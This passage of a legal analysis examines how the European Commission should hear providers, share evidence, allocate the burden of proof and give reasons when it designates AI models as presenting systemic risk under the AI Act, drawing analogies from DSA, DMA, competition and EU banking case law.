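The nearest model for everything beyond the minimum period is the procedure the Commission must follow before it fines a provider under the AI Act. The Commission first sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, up from 14 in the draft regulation. The reply can run to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, not counting annexes that serve purely as evidence and are proportionate in number and length.

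The Commission may disregard anything that arrives late. A document sent electronically counts as received on the day the Commission sends its acknowledgement, so a provider that files on the last evening risks missing the deadline. The procedure has no oral stage and no hearing officer, the official who settles procedural disputes in competition cases independently of the investigating team. A provider that wants more time or more documents therefore has to ask the department that is building the case against it.

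A provider facing designation can't insist on these rules, since they apply to it only by analogy. The Commission could justify a shorter period by noting that a designation imposes no penalty and concerns one model and seven criteria. But the evidence may be harder to answer than in a simple fining case. A provider that failed to publish a copyright policy can respond in a few days, while one that disputes benchmark results may need to repeat the tests. Twenty-one days seems a sensible default when the Commission relies on its own evaluation, and 10 working days when it relies mainly on figures the provider supplied.

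A court would probably not apply Article 13 of the implementing regulation to a deadline for commenting on a designation. The article lists what the Commission must consider when it sets a time limit "under Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 or this Regulation". Regulation 2024/1689 is the AI Act, so the phrase, read alone, covers such a deadline. But Article 1 limits the implementing regulation to evaluations and fines, and the Commission adopted it under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, which authorise rules on those subjects only. An implementing regulation can't go further than the provisions that authorise it.

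Little would change if Article 13 didn't apply to designation. It requires the Commission to weigh the facts, the law, the interests involved, the right to be heard and the need for speed, and the Charter would lead the Commission to consider much the same factors. The rule on extensions is more useful. A provider may ask for more time before the deadline expires, and the Commission then considers whether the request is well supported and whether the delay would harm the investigation. The Commission could follow this rule voluntarily with very little effort, and a reasoned refusal is much easier to defend in court than a failure to reply.

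Under Article 12 of the same regulation, periods begin on the working day after the event that triggers them. If a provider received preliminary findings on Monday 11 January 2027, a period of 10 working days would end on 25 January, and a period of 21 calendar days would end a week later, on 1 February.

Serving the findings can take longer than that if the provider is hard to reach. A company outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU, but providers of open-source models are exempt until a model is classified as presenting systemic risk. The Commission may therefore have to send its findings to a small laboratory abroad with no office or lawyer in the EU. It should keep proof of delivery, because a provider that never received the findings has not been heard.

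### Which documents the provider would see

Article 41(2)(b) of the Charter adds a right of access to the file, subject to legitimate interests in confidentiality and to professional and business secrecy. This right also applies to designations, independently of the AI Act. How it would work in practice has to be inferred by analogy, and the fining rules are again the most detailed model.

Those rules give the provider less access to the file than its outside advisers. The provider receives every document that the preliminary findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Only a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the whole file without redactions, and they may not tell their client what is in it. An adviser who takes a job with the provider or a competitor in the same markets during the investigation, or in the three years after it, must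 inform the Commission. The advisers may ask, within one week of gaining access, for a redacted version that their client may see, or for access for more outside advisers. The Commission grants these requests only in exceptional cases, when access is indispensable for the defence.

This arrangement would suit a designation fairly well, because the Commission has to compare the model with the most advanced ones and may hold unpublished test results for competitors' products. An outside expert could check whether the evaluators had given every model the same tools and the same number of attempts. But the engineers who built the model are usually the people best able to spot a mistake, and the expert can't show them the evidence. The Commission can reduce this problem by giving the provider all the results for its own model and restricting only the competitors' results to outside experts.

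Even the outside advisers have no right to see correspondence and internal documents of the Commission, the scientific panel, the AI Board or national authorities. This restriction is familiar in fining cases, but in a designation it could conceal the document that started the case. If that document was a qualified alert, the Commission might treat it as the panel's correspondence and withhold it. But the fining rules also require the Commission to provide the alert if the preliminary findings mention it. The regulation doesn't specify which rule prevails. The Commission would do best to attach the alert and withhold the panel's drafts and voting records. The provider could then see the allegation against it, and the experts could still deliberate freely.

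If the provider had to switch off its logs during testing, it depends on the evaluators' notes for a record of what happened. The Commission might class those notes as internal and withhold them. Competition practice supports disclosure, however, since the Commission's 2005 notice on access to the file lets companies see the results, terms of reference and methodology of a study the Commission has ordered.

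By analogy, a provider should receive the scores, the general design of the prompts, the tools used and the number of attempts. Disclosing the exact test questions is harder to justify, because the provider could train future models on them and questions about pathogens or cyberattacks may be dangerous in themselves. The fining rules allow access at the Commission's premises, so outside experts could read the questions there without taking copies.

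A provider should ask for all this during the hearing and not count on getting it later through the EU's rules on public access to documents. Bill Batchelor, a lawyer for ByteDance, TikTok's owner at the time, used those rules to request documents on the company's gatekeeper designation. *ByteDance's lawyer sees request for DMA documents rejected by EU judges* (Comte, 2026) reports that the General Court rejected the request in February 2026. ByteDance had meanwhile challenged the designation, and the judges held that the exception protecting court proceedings covered the documents.

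### Stripchat's case

The General Court recently decided a case in which a designated company complained about its hearing. On 20 December 2023, the Commission designated Stripchat, an adult video site run by the Cypriot company Technius, as a very large online platform. Technius sued on 29 February 2024, according to the notice of the action (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Technius v Commission*, 2024).

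The dispute was mainly about how to count users. Technius put Stripchat's monthly average at 31.8 million, below the DSA threshold of 45 million. The Commission estimated about 62 million and accused the company of artificially lowering its figure by leaving out "bounce" visits, in which people leave a site almost at once. The court accepted the Commission's method, according to Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA*.

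On 14 October 2026 the General Court dismissed the action. The official keywords, reproduced in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026), include the right to be heard under Article 41(2) of the Charter, the duty to state reasons, good administration, legal certainty and equal treatment. They also include a challenge to the legality of the DSA's designation rules. Since the action failed, neither the hearing nor the reasons had a defect serious enough for the Court to annul the designation.

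An AI provider could distinguish the case on two grounds. First, the judges could apply the DSA's express rule on hearings, whereas an AI provider would argue from the Charter and Article 94. Second, Stripchat's designation depended on its number of users. To get below the threshold, Technius would have had to persuade the Commission to exclude more than 17 million of its 62 million users. An AI provider would face no such margin under Annex XIII, where a good argument about one or two criteria might change the overall assessment.

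The Commission could cite ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation that intervened on its side and argued in *EU Court of Justice* that the Commission must thoroughly investigate any attempt to avoid designation. AI providers also have reasons to present their models as less capable or less popular than they are. A fair hearing doesn't oblige the Commission to accept what a provider says, and the Commission can ask for the records behind a figure before changing its mind.

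The case also concerns a designation that ended before judgment. The Commission had withdrawn Stripchat's status in 2025, but Technius still asked for annulment at the hearing that November. *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation* (Brandstätter, 2025) reports that the company used new user data to argue that the site should never have been designated. The General Court held that the company still had an interest in a ruling. EU case law distinguishes withdrawal, which ends a decision for the future, from annulment, which removes it from the start. Stripchat had to meet the stricter duties while it was designated, and platforms in that class also pay the Commission an annual supervisory fee.

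For the same reason, Punto Informatico was wrong to conclude that Stripchat must now comply with the stricter duties. The dismissal leaves the 2023 decision valid for the period when it applied, but does not bring it back into force. An AI provider could likewise continue its case after the Commission lifts its designation, at least if the designation had lasting consequences.

Technius has until late December to appeal on points of law. Whether or not it does, more rulings may follow, as Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists challenges by Pornhub, XNXX and XVideos as pending. The rights of the defence also came up in Meta's challenge to its gatekeeper designation, according to the keywords of the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2026) of 3 June.

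### When a defective hearing brings down the decision

EU judges usually annul a decision for a procedural mistake only if the outcome might have been different without it. The Court of Justice applied this test in *M.G. and N.R.* (2013), a case about the detention of migrants. The provider has to show that a different outcome was possible, but it need not prove that the Commission would have decided otherwise.

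*Foshan Shunde* (2009) shows how little a company may have to prove about a procedural error's effect on the result. The Commission had changed its view of a Chinese maker of ironing boards and sent the Council its proposal for anti-dumping duties before the company's 10 days for comments were over. The Court of Justice annulled the duties for that company because a different result could not be wholly excluded, since the company could have defended itself better without the error.

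A provider still has to say specifically what it would have told the Commission. Suppose the Commission designates a model partly because it has 14,000 business users, and never discloses that figure. If the provider can show that 6,000 of those accounts belong to another model, the remaining 8,000 fall below the 10,000 at which Annex XIII presumes a high market impact. The Commission might then have weighed the criteria differently. A provider gives the court no reason to think so if it says only that it would have "contested the user data", or if it would have repeated an objection the Commission had already answered.

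The effect of failing to disclose a document depends on whether it hurts or helps the company's case. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a cement cartel case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot rely on a document against a company if it failed to disclose it. The company must then show that the Commission would have reached a different result without that document. If the document would have helped the company, the company only has to show that it could have been useful for its defence. This second rule makes it risky for the Commission to withhold test results that favour an AI provider. A designation might stand without one unfavourable benchmark out of eight, but failure to disclose a run in which the model performed badly, suggesting lower capability, could be enough to annul it.

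Because the Commission has so much discretion in a qualitative designation, it is more exposed to these arguments than in a case decided by a calculation. The provider can nearly always explain how its comments might have changed the decision. The Commission's best protection is to record how it dealt with each comment and to explain in the decision which findings would have been enough on their own to justify designation.

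If a court annulled a designation because the hearing was defective, the Commission could hold a proper hearing and designate the model again. But *Technius* took more than two and a half years from application to judgment, and by then an AI model may have few users left. The designation would normally stay in force until the judgment. Annulment would still remove the legal basis for any fine under Article 55, so the Commission would risk losing its later enforcement by skipping a two-week hearing.

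### When the Commission can't wait

Urgency can justify a shorter hearing, or occasionally none. If Article 94 covers designations, it allows this exception but requires a hearing and a prompt review afterwards. If it doesn't, the Commission is not bound by the 10-day minimum but also loses its clearest legal basis for going without a hearing. It would have to justify the restriction under the Charter alone, which requires that limits on rights have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate.

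The Court of Justice has been strict about claims of urgency even where security is at stake. In *People's Mojahedin* (2011), it upheld the annulment of a Council decision that kept an Iranian opposition group on the EU's terrorist list. The Council had not told the group about new evidence before deciding, and had not shown that the matter was too urgent to allow this. The Court distinguished this from the first freezing of a group's funds, which has to come as a surprise because the group could otherwise move the money.

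The strongest case for designating an AI model without warning its provider is when the provider is about to publish the weights. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, and notice of a designation might prompt the provider to publish sooner. Most other cases are weaker. For example, a model that has been available through an ordinary interface for eight months doesn't become an emergency when the AI Office finishes its report, and an authority that caused the delay will struggle to rely on urgency.

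A rushed designation may also do little immediately, because it doesn't take a model off the market and the provider needs time to carry out the duties that come with it. The Commission can order urgent interim measures before opening a fining case, including keeping a model off the market, but only if it finds a prima facie infringement. A provider can't infringe Article 55 before the article applies to its model, so the Commission has to designate the model before it can use interim measures to enforce that article, unless the provider has breached some other duty, such as the duty to notify a model with high-impact capabilities.

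This gives officials a reason to hurry in the rare case of an imminent release. They should first consider Article 93, which allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and does not expressly limit that power to designated models. If that won't work, giving the provider three working days to comment on a short statement of the danger would be much easier to defend than holding no hearing. A full hearing could follow while the designation was in force.

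### An illustrative timetable

The following timetable is illustrative and has no legal force. It assumes an ordinary case in which the AI Office has finished its evaluation, and it uses the fining rules where the AI Act has no provision. Day 0 is a Monday.

| Day | Step | Choice | What speaks for each option |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | The AI Office prepares the file | Use public results for competing models, or confidential ones | Public results need no clearance. Confidential ones may be more recent and comparable. |
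| 0 | The Commission sends preliminary findings and the documents behind them | Cover all seven criteria in detail, or mainly the decisive ones | Detail makes a second round less likely. A shorter text is easier to answer, but the Commission can't add new adverse points later without another hearing. |
| 3 | Access to the wider file begins | Admit outside experts to the full file, or give the provider redacted copies | Experts can check the comparisons. Redacted copies reach the engineers who know the model. |
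| 10 | Advisers make their last requests for documents | Release more, or refuse with reasons | Release removes a ground of challenge. Refusal protects test questions and competitors' secrets. |
| 21 | The provider replies in writing | Allow 21 days, or 10 working days | The longer period leaves time to repeat tests. The shorter one suits a case built on the provider's own figures. |
| 25 | Evaluators and engineers meet | Hold a technical meeting, or decide on paper | A meeting can clear up errors in settings and prompts. Paper is enough if the dispute is purely legal. |
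| 35 | The AI Office sends the results of any new tests | Repeat the disputed tests, or drop them | New tests strengthen a result the case depends on. Dropping a marginal one saves two weeks. |
| 42 | The provider comments on the new results | Allow a week, or skip the step | The provider needs the week if the Commission will use anything new against it. |
| 49 | The Commission decides | Designate, or close the case | The outcome depends on the evidence after correction. |

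The AI Office has to start work on confidential material before it sends its findings. Under the fining rules, a company has a week to object to the disclosure of its secrets. If the Commission decides to disclose them anyway, it must notify the company and then wait at least another week. If the AI Office started this process only after sending its findings, competitors' objections could use up most of the provider's time to reply.

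The risk of a procedural error is highest around day 35, when new tests may show that the model is weaker than the Commission thought on one benchmark and stronger on another. The Commission will be tempted to use the stronger result without asking the provider for comments, which would repeat the mistake in *Foshan Shunde*. If a competitor releases a better model during the seven weeks, the Commission should address that in the decision, but it needs another round of comments only if it relies on new evidence against the provider.

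If the case rests on the provider's own figures and nobody disputes the tests, the Commission could receive the reply on day 14 and decide on day 21. If the provider plans to release the weights, the Commission could offer the full seven weeks in return for a written commitment to delay the release until the decision, and use the shorter procedure if the provider declines.

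## What the provider has to prove, and when it can ask again

If the evidence is still inconclusive after a fair hearing, the outcome can depend on who bears the burden of proof. The provider bears it above the compute threshold, and the Commission bears it below. Suppose two models produce such contradictory test results that nobody can tell whether either matches the leading models. If one provider used 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train its model and the other used 9 × 10^24, the first model stays in the systemic-risk class and the second should stay out.

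### Two burdens

A provider whose model is above the threshold has to show that the model is an exception. Article 52, as published on the European Commission's website, allows the provider to submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification to demonstrate that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments don't demonstrate this, the Commission rejects them and the model stays classified as presenting systemic risk.

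A model's training compute creates a presumption that it has high-impact capabilities, but the exception depends on its risk. A provider could argue for the exception by showing that a large training run produced a weak model. If a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations performs no better than models trained with a tenth of that, it lacks high-impact capabilities and so cannot present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. It would be much harder to argue that a highly capable model is harmless. The provider could point to its safety filters, but Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to mitigate that risk. If filters were enough to remove a model from this class, its provider would no longer have to maintain them under that article.

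Article 52(4), the basis for a qualitative designation, contains neither a presumption nor the word "exceptionally". The ordinary rule of EU administrative law therefore applies, and an institution must establish the facts behind an adverse decision. No court has confirmed this for AI models, but the wording is hard to read another way. The Commission has to show equivalent capabilities or impact, while the provider only has to show that the evidence doesn't support that conclusion.

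The qualitative route contains one presumption that the provider has to answer, which Annex XIII attaches to 10,000 registered business users. A provider would also be unwise to rely on the burden of proof and say nothing, since a bare denial does little to weaken a coherent set of test results.

### ByteDance's attempt to escape the DMA

The DMA's rule on exceptions is worded almost like Article 52(2), and the General Court of the European Union's *Bytedance v Commission* (2024) shows how much a company may have to prove under it. The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three sets of thresholds:

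- annual EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of €75 billion in the last one, with the same service available in at least three member states
- 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU
- those user numbers in each of the last three financial years

ByteDance didn't dispute that it met the Digital Markets Act's thresholds for gatekeepers. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022. The company argued that TikTok was nevertheless an exception, but the Commission rejected its arguments without opening a market investigation, the longer inquiry that the Act provides for serious challenges.

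ByteDance argued that raising doubts about the presumptions should have been enough. The General Court, which had already refused to suspend the designation, disagreed on 17 July 2024. It cited the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in Article 3(5) of the DMA and held that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that its arguments call the presumptions into question, but does not have to disprove them conclusively.

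ByteDance's arguments failed mostly because they lacked detail. The company said it had no "ecosystem" of connected services like Meta's or Alphabet's, but it didn't describe its own services or how they related to one another. The judges accepted that a company rebutting a presumption doesn't have to take "excessive or unrealistic steps", but describing its own products was not such a step.

ByteDance also argued that TikTok's users were not locked in because they used other social networks too. But its own data showed that more than 65 percent of the users of each network it examined also used two others, so this could hardly make TikTok exceptional. ByteDance had also given no figures for how intensively people used each network. An AI provider would have the same problem if it argued that its customers also use competitors' models.

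The Commission wrongly dismissed ByteDance's EU turnover of less than €7.5 billion as irrelevant because the company's market value exceeded the alternative threshold. The judges found that low turnover could count in combination with other evidence, but that the error could not have changed the result because ByteDance's other arguments on the point had failed. Such an error, like a defective hearing, would be harder to excuse in a qualitative designation.

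The General Court applied the same standard to Meta in a June 2026 judgment, reproduced in kanzlei.biz's *EuG* (2026). Meta had cited a figure showing that 73 percent of people used more than one messaging service. The figure covered only Germany in 2021, and the judges agreed with the Commission that it was not enough to assess the whole EU.

Some companies have persuaded the Commission not to designate their services. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, the Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its browser outright. It opened market investigations into Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service, and designated none of them.

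### The appeal and the Advocate General's opinion

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice and argued at the hearing in May that it only had to "call into question" its gatekeeper status, not disprove it (Crofts 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). According to a Wolters Kluwer blog post, ByteDance distinguished the proof needed to avoid designation altogether from the lesser proof needed to obtain a market investigation, and accused the General Court of merging the two. The Commission replied that Article 3(5) contains a single standard. The post is somewhat sympathetic to ByteDance, since a company that files its evidence only once cannot easily predict how much the Commission will want.

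On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, who advises the judges before they decide, proposed dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, reports that Biondi criticised the General Court's use of the word "exceptionally" but kept its standard, which requires a company's arguments to be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses".

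Biondi also concluded that the Commission must open a market investigation when a company meets that standard, even though the DMA uses the word "may", because the Commission cannot simply reject compelling arguments. In *Meta*, the General Court had read "may" as giving the Commission discretion, but the result did not depend on that reading because the court had already found Meta's arguments too weak to qualify.

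Biondi was stricter on timing than the General Court. In *Meta*, the General Court refused to consider a document that the company had not given the Commission during the administrative procedure. Biondi thinks a company must submit everything with the notification itself. The opinion covers only part of the appeal and does not bind the Court of Justice, which had not ruled by early December 2026.

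### Competition law in reverse

Schrepel objects that this reverses the method of competition law. Under Article 102 TFEU, which prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position, the authority must prove the infringement. A very large market share counts as evidence of dominance, but the company can rebut that evidence under the ordinary rules of proof and may bring new evidence to the General Court. If the company submits evidence during the procedure that its conduct could not shut out competitors, the Commission must analyse that evidence. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments for the phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it only in *Bytedance*. He attributes the reversal to the design of the DMA, not to a mistake by Biondi.

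Legislators wanted numerical thresholds so that the Commission could act sooner than competition law allowed. As the General Court recounts, the legislators noted that competition enforcement comes only after the conduct and requires a long inquiry into complex facts in each case. But thresholds may also catch a company that is still challenging the dominant ones, which is how ByteDance presented TikTok at the hearing, according to Courthouse News.

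The same choice is easier to defend for AI models above the compute threshold. Their providers know how they trained them and can test them before anyone else, so it makes sense to ask them for proof. Schrepel's criticism has less force against qualitative designation, where legislators left the burden of proof with the Commission and gave it no presumption to rely on. That route more closely resembles the DMA's market investigation into a company below the thresholds, which the Commission should try to finish within 12 months, although the AI Act sets no such target.

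### When the company doesn't have the data

Zalando, an online fashion retailer, lost its case because it couldn't separate users who had interacted with other sellers' content from those who hadn't. It sells its own stock and also lets other sellers use its site through a Partner Programme. The Commission designated the site under the DSA based on a count of more than 83 million monthly users, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025). Zalando argued that only users who had interacted with the partners' content should count. It estimated their number at around 30 million from the value of the partners' sales, according to Slaughter and May's *Zalando loses its challenge against DSA VLOP designation*.

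Sales are a poor measure of who saw the partners' offers, because someone who buys a coat from Zalando may have looked at several partners' coats first. On 3 September 2025 the General Court held that, because Zalando could not identify which users had been exposed to the partners' information, the Commission could treat all its users as exposed (quoted in Euronews, 2025). Table.Media's *DSA* (2025) reported that Zalando planned to appeal.

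The Commission could use this reasoning in a qualitative designation even though it bears the burden of proof. Suppose a chatbot has 20 million registered users in the EU and distributes their questions among three models, but the provider kept no record of which users reached which model. The Commission might then attribute all 20 million to each model. The provider could answer that Zalando had a legal duty to publish user numbers for its platform, while the AI Act doesn't require a provider below the compute threshold to count registered users for each model. The inference would be weaker still for users of downloaded weights. A provider of a hosted service would be prudent to keep records for each model before the Commission asks.

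### A bank that called itself low-risk

Under EU banking law, the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises eurozone banks with assets above €30 billion unless "particular circumstances" make it inappropriate to classify them as significant. Landeskreditbank, a public development bank owned by the German state of Baden-Württemberg, tried to use this exception, arguing that it had a low-risk profile and that German supervision would be sufficient (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2017).

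The General Court dismissed the case. According to Pinsent Masons, the exception required proof that national authorities would be better able to achieve the law's objectives, and the bank had argued only that they would do well enough. In practice, therefore, the bank had to prove that the exception applied. It complained on appeal that nobody could ever prove such circumstances, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg* (2019) records. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal.

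An AI provider above the compute threshold is in a similar position, because it too relies on an exception to a numerical rule. The banking rules also required an assessment of the individual bank, not of a category of banks. Article 52(2) similarly refers to a model's "specific characteristics", which suggests that a provider can't succeed with a general claim, such as one about all models of a certain size.

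In *Landeskreditbank*, the ECB took the view that a bank's risk profile was irrelevant when classifying it. Under Article 52(2) of the AI Act, however, the provider has to demonstrate that its model does not present systemic risk. The Commission therefore could not cite *Landeskreditbank* as a reason to ignore evidence that a model is safe.

### What carries over to each AI Act route

No EU court has applied these judgments to the AI Act. The table sets out how far each point would probably extend by analogy.

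| Point | Notified model | Model the provider failed to notify | Qualitative designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company must prove the exception | Yes, and the AI Act's wording is clear | Probably, once the Commission has established the compute | No, because there is no general presumption to rebut |
| Raising doubt is not enough | Yes, and the standard may be higher than under the DMA | Probably | No, because serious doubt may defeat the Commission's case |
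| Compelling arguments require an investigation | Only indirectly, because Article 52 has no investigation stage | Only indirectly | The Commission has to investigate anyway |
| Evidence must come with the notification | The wording supports this, but the timing makes it harsh | No, because there was no notification | No, the provider answers at the hearing |
| Missing data can count against the company | Yes | Yes, particularly records of compute | Sometimes, mainly for user numbers |

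A provider above the threshold might argue for a lower standard than ByteDance faced because Article 52 omits the word "manifestly", but the omission could instead imply a higher one. In the DMA, that word helps decide whether a company gets an investigation. Article 52 has no such intermediate stage, so the provider must directly "demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risk. ByteDance regarded the corresponding DMA test as harder than the "manifestly" test.

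The provider has a better argument when its evidence is solid but inconclusive. Under Article 52(3), the Commission must reject arguments that are insufficiently substantiated "and" have failed to demonstrate the absence of risk. If the arguments are well substantiated, the provider can say that the two conditions are not both met and that the Commission should look further. *Meta* supports this, because the General Court insisted there on a diligent examination using the most complete and reliable information possible. The Commission could ask for more test results before deciding, which would achieve much the same as the investigation that Biondi considers compulsory under the DMA.

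Biondi's rule on timing would cause difficulty for AI providers. A company notifying under the DMA describes a service that has had users for years, whereas an AI provider may have to notify before it has finished training the model. Suppose a provider plans a 60-day training run on 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. Together the chips would perform about 6.9 × 10^23 operations a day and cross the threshold after about 14.5 days. The provider would know this from its plans, so its two weeks to notify could expire before the run began.

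At that point the provider could offer only forecasts and results from smaller models. Requiring final test results would be unrealistic, and *Bytedance* rules out requiring unrealistic steps. The provider should file what it has, say which results will follow and when, and ask the Commission to take them into account. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so the Commission has time to consider the later results.

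A provider that failed to notify has no notification to attach arguments to, so a literal reading of Article 52(2) would deny it the exception. That would be harsh on a provider that honestly estimated its compute at just under the threshold. The Commission can avoid this by considering the same arguments at the hearing before it designates the model.

### Asking for a reassessment

Under Article 52(5), the provider of a qualitatively designated model can ask the Commission to reassess it. The provider must wait at least six months after the designation, and the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. The Commission must take the request into account and "may" decide to reassess the model, but it does not have to. If it reassesses the model and maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The text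 sets no new waiting period after a refusal to reassess and no deadline for the Commission's reply.

Reassessment cannot replace a court challenge, because the deadline to sue passes before the provider can request it. If the Commission notified a designation on 1 March 2027, the provider would have until about 11 May to sue but could not request reassessment until 1 September. Neither reassessment nor anything else in the AI Act is comparable to the internal review available to banks. A bank has a month to ask the ECB's Administrative Board of Review to examine whether a decision was lawful in procedure and substance, and the board must give its opinion within two months.

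Here is a request that would qualify. The Commission designated a model because it solved 64 percent of the problems in a difficult programming test, on which the leading models then scored between 61 and 67 percent. Seven months later, four new models score between 84 and 90 percent. The provider repeats the test with the same tools and number of attempts for every model, and its own model still scores about 64 percent. Other people can check the results, and the competing models did not exist when the Commission decided. Because the legal test is comparative, the provider would have a strong case unless the designation also rested on reach. This holds even if the Commission replies that the designated model is as dangerous as it was before, which may be true.

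Suppose instead that the provider complains that the original evaluators gave its model ten attempts at each problem and its competitors only one. This could be a serious error, but if the provider had the evaluators' notes before the designation, the reason is not new, and the provider should have raised it at the hearing or in an action for annulment. If the provider discovers the error only after the designation, it is less clear whether the reason counts as new, because the error itself was made earlier. Article 4 of the DMA expressly allows the Commission to reconsider a designation based on incorrect information, but Article 52(5) has no equivalent.

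Providers may also try to create new reasons by changing their products, as Meta did with Marketplace, Facebook's section for buying and selling goods. Meta introduced restrictions in December 2023 and January 2024, and in April 2025 the Commission ended Marketplace's designation because it no longer had 10,000 business users, according to the judgment on kanzlei.biz. An AI provider might try the same by closing business accounts, but Annex XIII counts businesses to which the model "has been made available", and closing their accounts does not obviously change that. A new safety filter would also be a new fact, but it would not change the underlying model's capabilities.

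Reassessment appears to be unavailable for the other models in the class, because Article 52(5) covers only models designated under Article 52(4). That excludes models classified through notification and those the Commission designates because the provider failed to notify. The DMA, by contrast, allows reconsideration of any gatekeeper designation, including one based on numerical thresholds. Under the AI Act, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations in 2024 could therefore remain in the class long after better models appeared, while an equally capable model designated on qualitative criteria could be removed.

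The provider of the older model could argue that equal treatment requires the Commission to consider a similar request. It could also point to Article 52(6), which obliges the Commission to keep its list of models up to date. Neither argument gives it a clear right to a new assessment. Raising the compute threshold above 1.1 × 10^25 would help the provider more, because it would no longer need to prove an exception.

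## Writing the reasons for the decision

Once the Commission has heard the provider and decided to designate the model, it must explain its decision in writing. Article 296 TFEU requires the EU institutions to give reasons for their legal acts, and Article 41(2)(c) of the Charter requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions. Both bind the Commission directly, even though Article 52 of the AI Act doesn't mention reasons. The provider needs the reasons to judge whether suing is worthwhile, and the court needs them to review the decision. The Court of Justice explained this in a 2021 case about bank levies, and *CJEU Joined Cases C-584/20 P and C-621/20 P / Judgment* (2021), a page of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), quotes the passage.

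Whether the Commission has given adequate reasons for a designation is a separate question from whether those reasons are correct. A court can annul a designation for inadequate reasons even if the model does match the most advanced models, and a clearly explained designation can rest on false facts. The European Court of Justice treated the two questions separately in *Kadi II* (2013). The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a United Nations committee had listed him as linked to al-Qaeda. The Commission relied on the committee's summary, which contained five allegations. The Court found one of them, that Kadi's firms in Albania had funnelled money to extremists, too vague because it named neither the firms nor the extremists and gave no dates. The other four were specific enough, although one described only a possibility. Kadi still won, because no evidence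 supported three of the four, and the fourth concerned events in 1992, too long ago to justify keeping him on the list in 2008.

A provider that gets a decision annulled only because the reasons were inadequate may not gain much, since the Commission can adopt the same decision again with adequate reasons, just as it can after a defective hearing. In the bank levy case, the Court kept the annulled decision in effect for up to six months while the authority replaced it. But the Commission can't normally give missing reasons for the first time in court, because the provider needs them to decide whether to sue.

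How much the Commission has to write depends on the context, including what the provider already knows from the hearing. Under *Kadi II* it must give "individual, specific and concrete reasons", but it doesn't have to respond in detail to every comment.

### Examining the evidence carefully

Good reasons depend on good preparation. The leading case on this is the European Court of Justice's *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991). A German university had imported a Japanese electron microscope duty-free under an exemption that applied only if nobody in the Community made apparatus of equivalent scientific value. Customs later demanded DM 31,110, and the Commission decided that a Philips microscope was equivalent.

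The Court accepted that the Commission needs some freedom when it makes complex technical assessments. It held that this freedom makes the procedural guarantees more important. The Commission must examine all the relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons. The Commission had done none of these things. It admitted that it always followed its group of experts because it had no other source of information, yet nothing showed that the group knew enough about chemistry, biology or geography, or had asked anyone who did. The university had no chance to comment. The reasons merely repeated the wording of an earlier decision, so the university couldn't tell whether the Commission had made a mistake.

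This case is an unusually close parallel for a qualitative designation, which also depends on whether one technical product is equivalent to another. One part of the judgment doesn't carry over, because the customs rules required the authorities to establish equivalence "for certain" and the AI Act sets no such standard. But the duty of careful examination is general, and the Court applied it by analogy to the sanctions in *Kadi II*. No court has applied it to an AI model yet, but it is hard to see why one would refuse.

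For the AI Office, the duty matters most when evaluations conflict. Suppose an outside laboratory reports that a model solved 44 percent of a set of programming tasks, and the Office's own evaluators report 69 percent. Staff should find out what differed, such as the tools or the time limit, and then test the model and its leading competitors under the same conditions. They should not average the two scores, because the result would describe neither test. If they can't explain the gap, they should say so in the decision and state whether the lower figure would still support the conclusion. Leaving out the laboratory's result because it is inconvenient would breach the duty even if the higher figure turned out to be correct.

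The microscope case also affects who should weigh the evidence. If the scientific panel's rapporteur and two contributors are all computer scientists, and the designation depends on whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, they need advice from a biologist. The Commission should record in the decision which fields its advisers covered.

### Disagreeing with the scientific panel

The scientific panel only advises, so the Commission may disagree with it. The rule on how to disagree comes from *Pfizer* (2002), in which the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, reviewed a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. The EU's scientific committee for animal nutrition had concluded that this use posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the concern, but the Council banned it across the EU as a precaution.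 Under the test, quoted in Segnana's *The Precautionary Principle* (2002), an institution that disregards a scientific opinion must explain why, giving specific reasons by comparison with the opinion's findings. Its reasoning must also be of a scientific level "at least commensurate with that of the opinion in question".

The Council met that test by drawing on parts of the committee's own analysis and on other studies, and the court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, including the one about reasons (UN Environment Programme [UNEP], 2002). Not everything an advisory body writes counts as an opinion. When the committee received a Danish study on live rats, it remarked only that the study added nothing new. The court did not treat this remark as a scientific opinion, because the committee had not followed its rules of procedure or given reasons. By analogy, the Commission wouldn't have to rebut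 a sceptical email from two panel members at the same length as a formal opinion, though it should still address any good point in it.

How demanding the rule is for a panel alert depends on what the Commission does with the alert.

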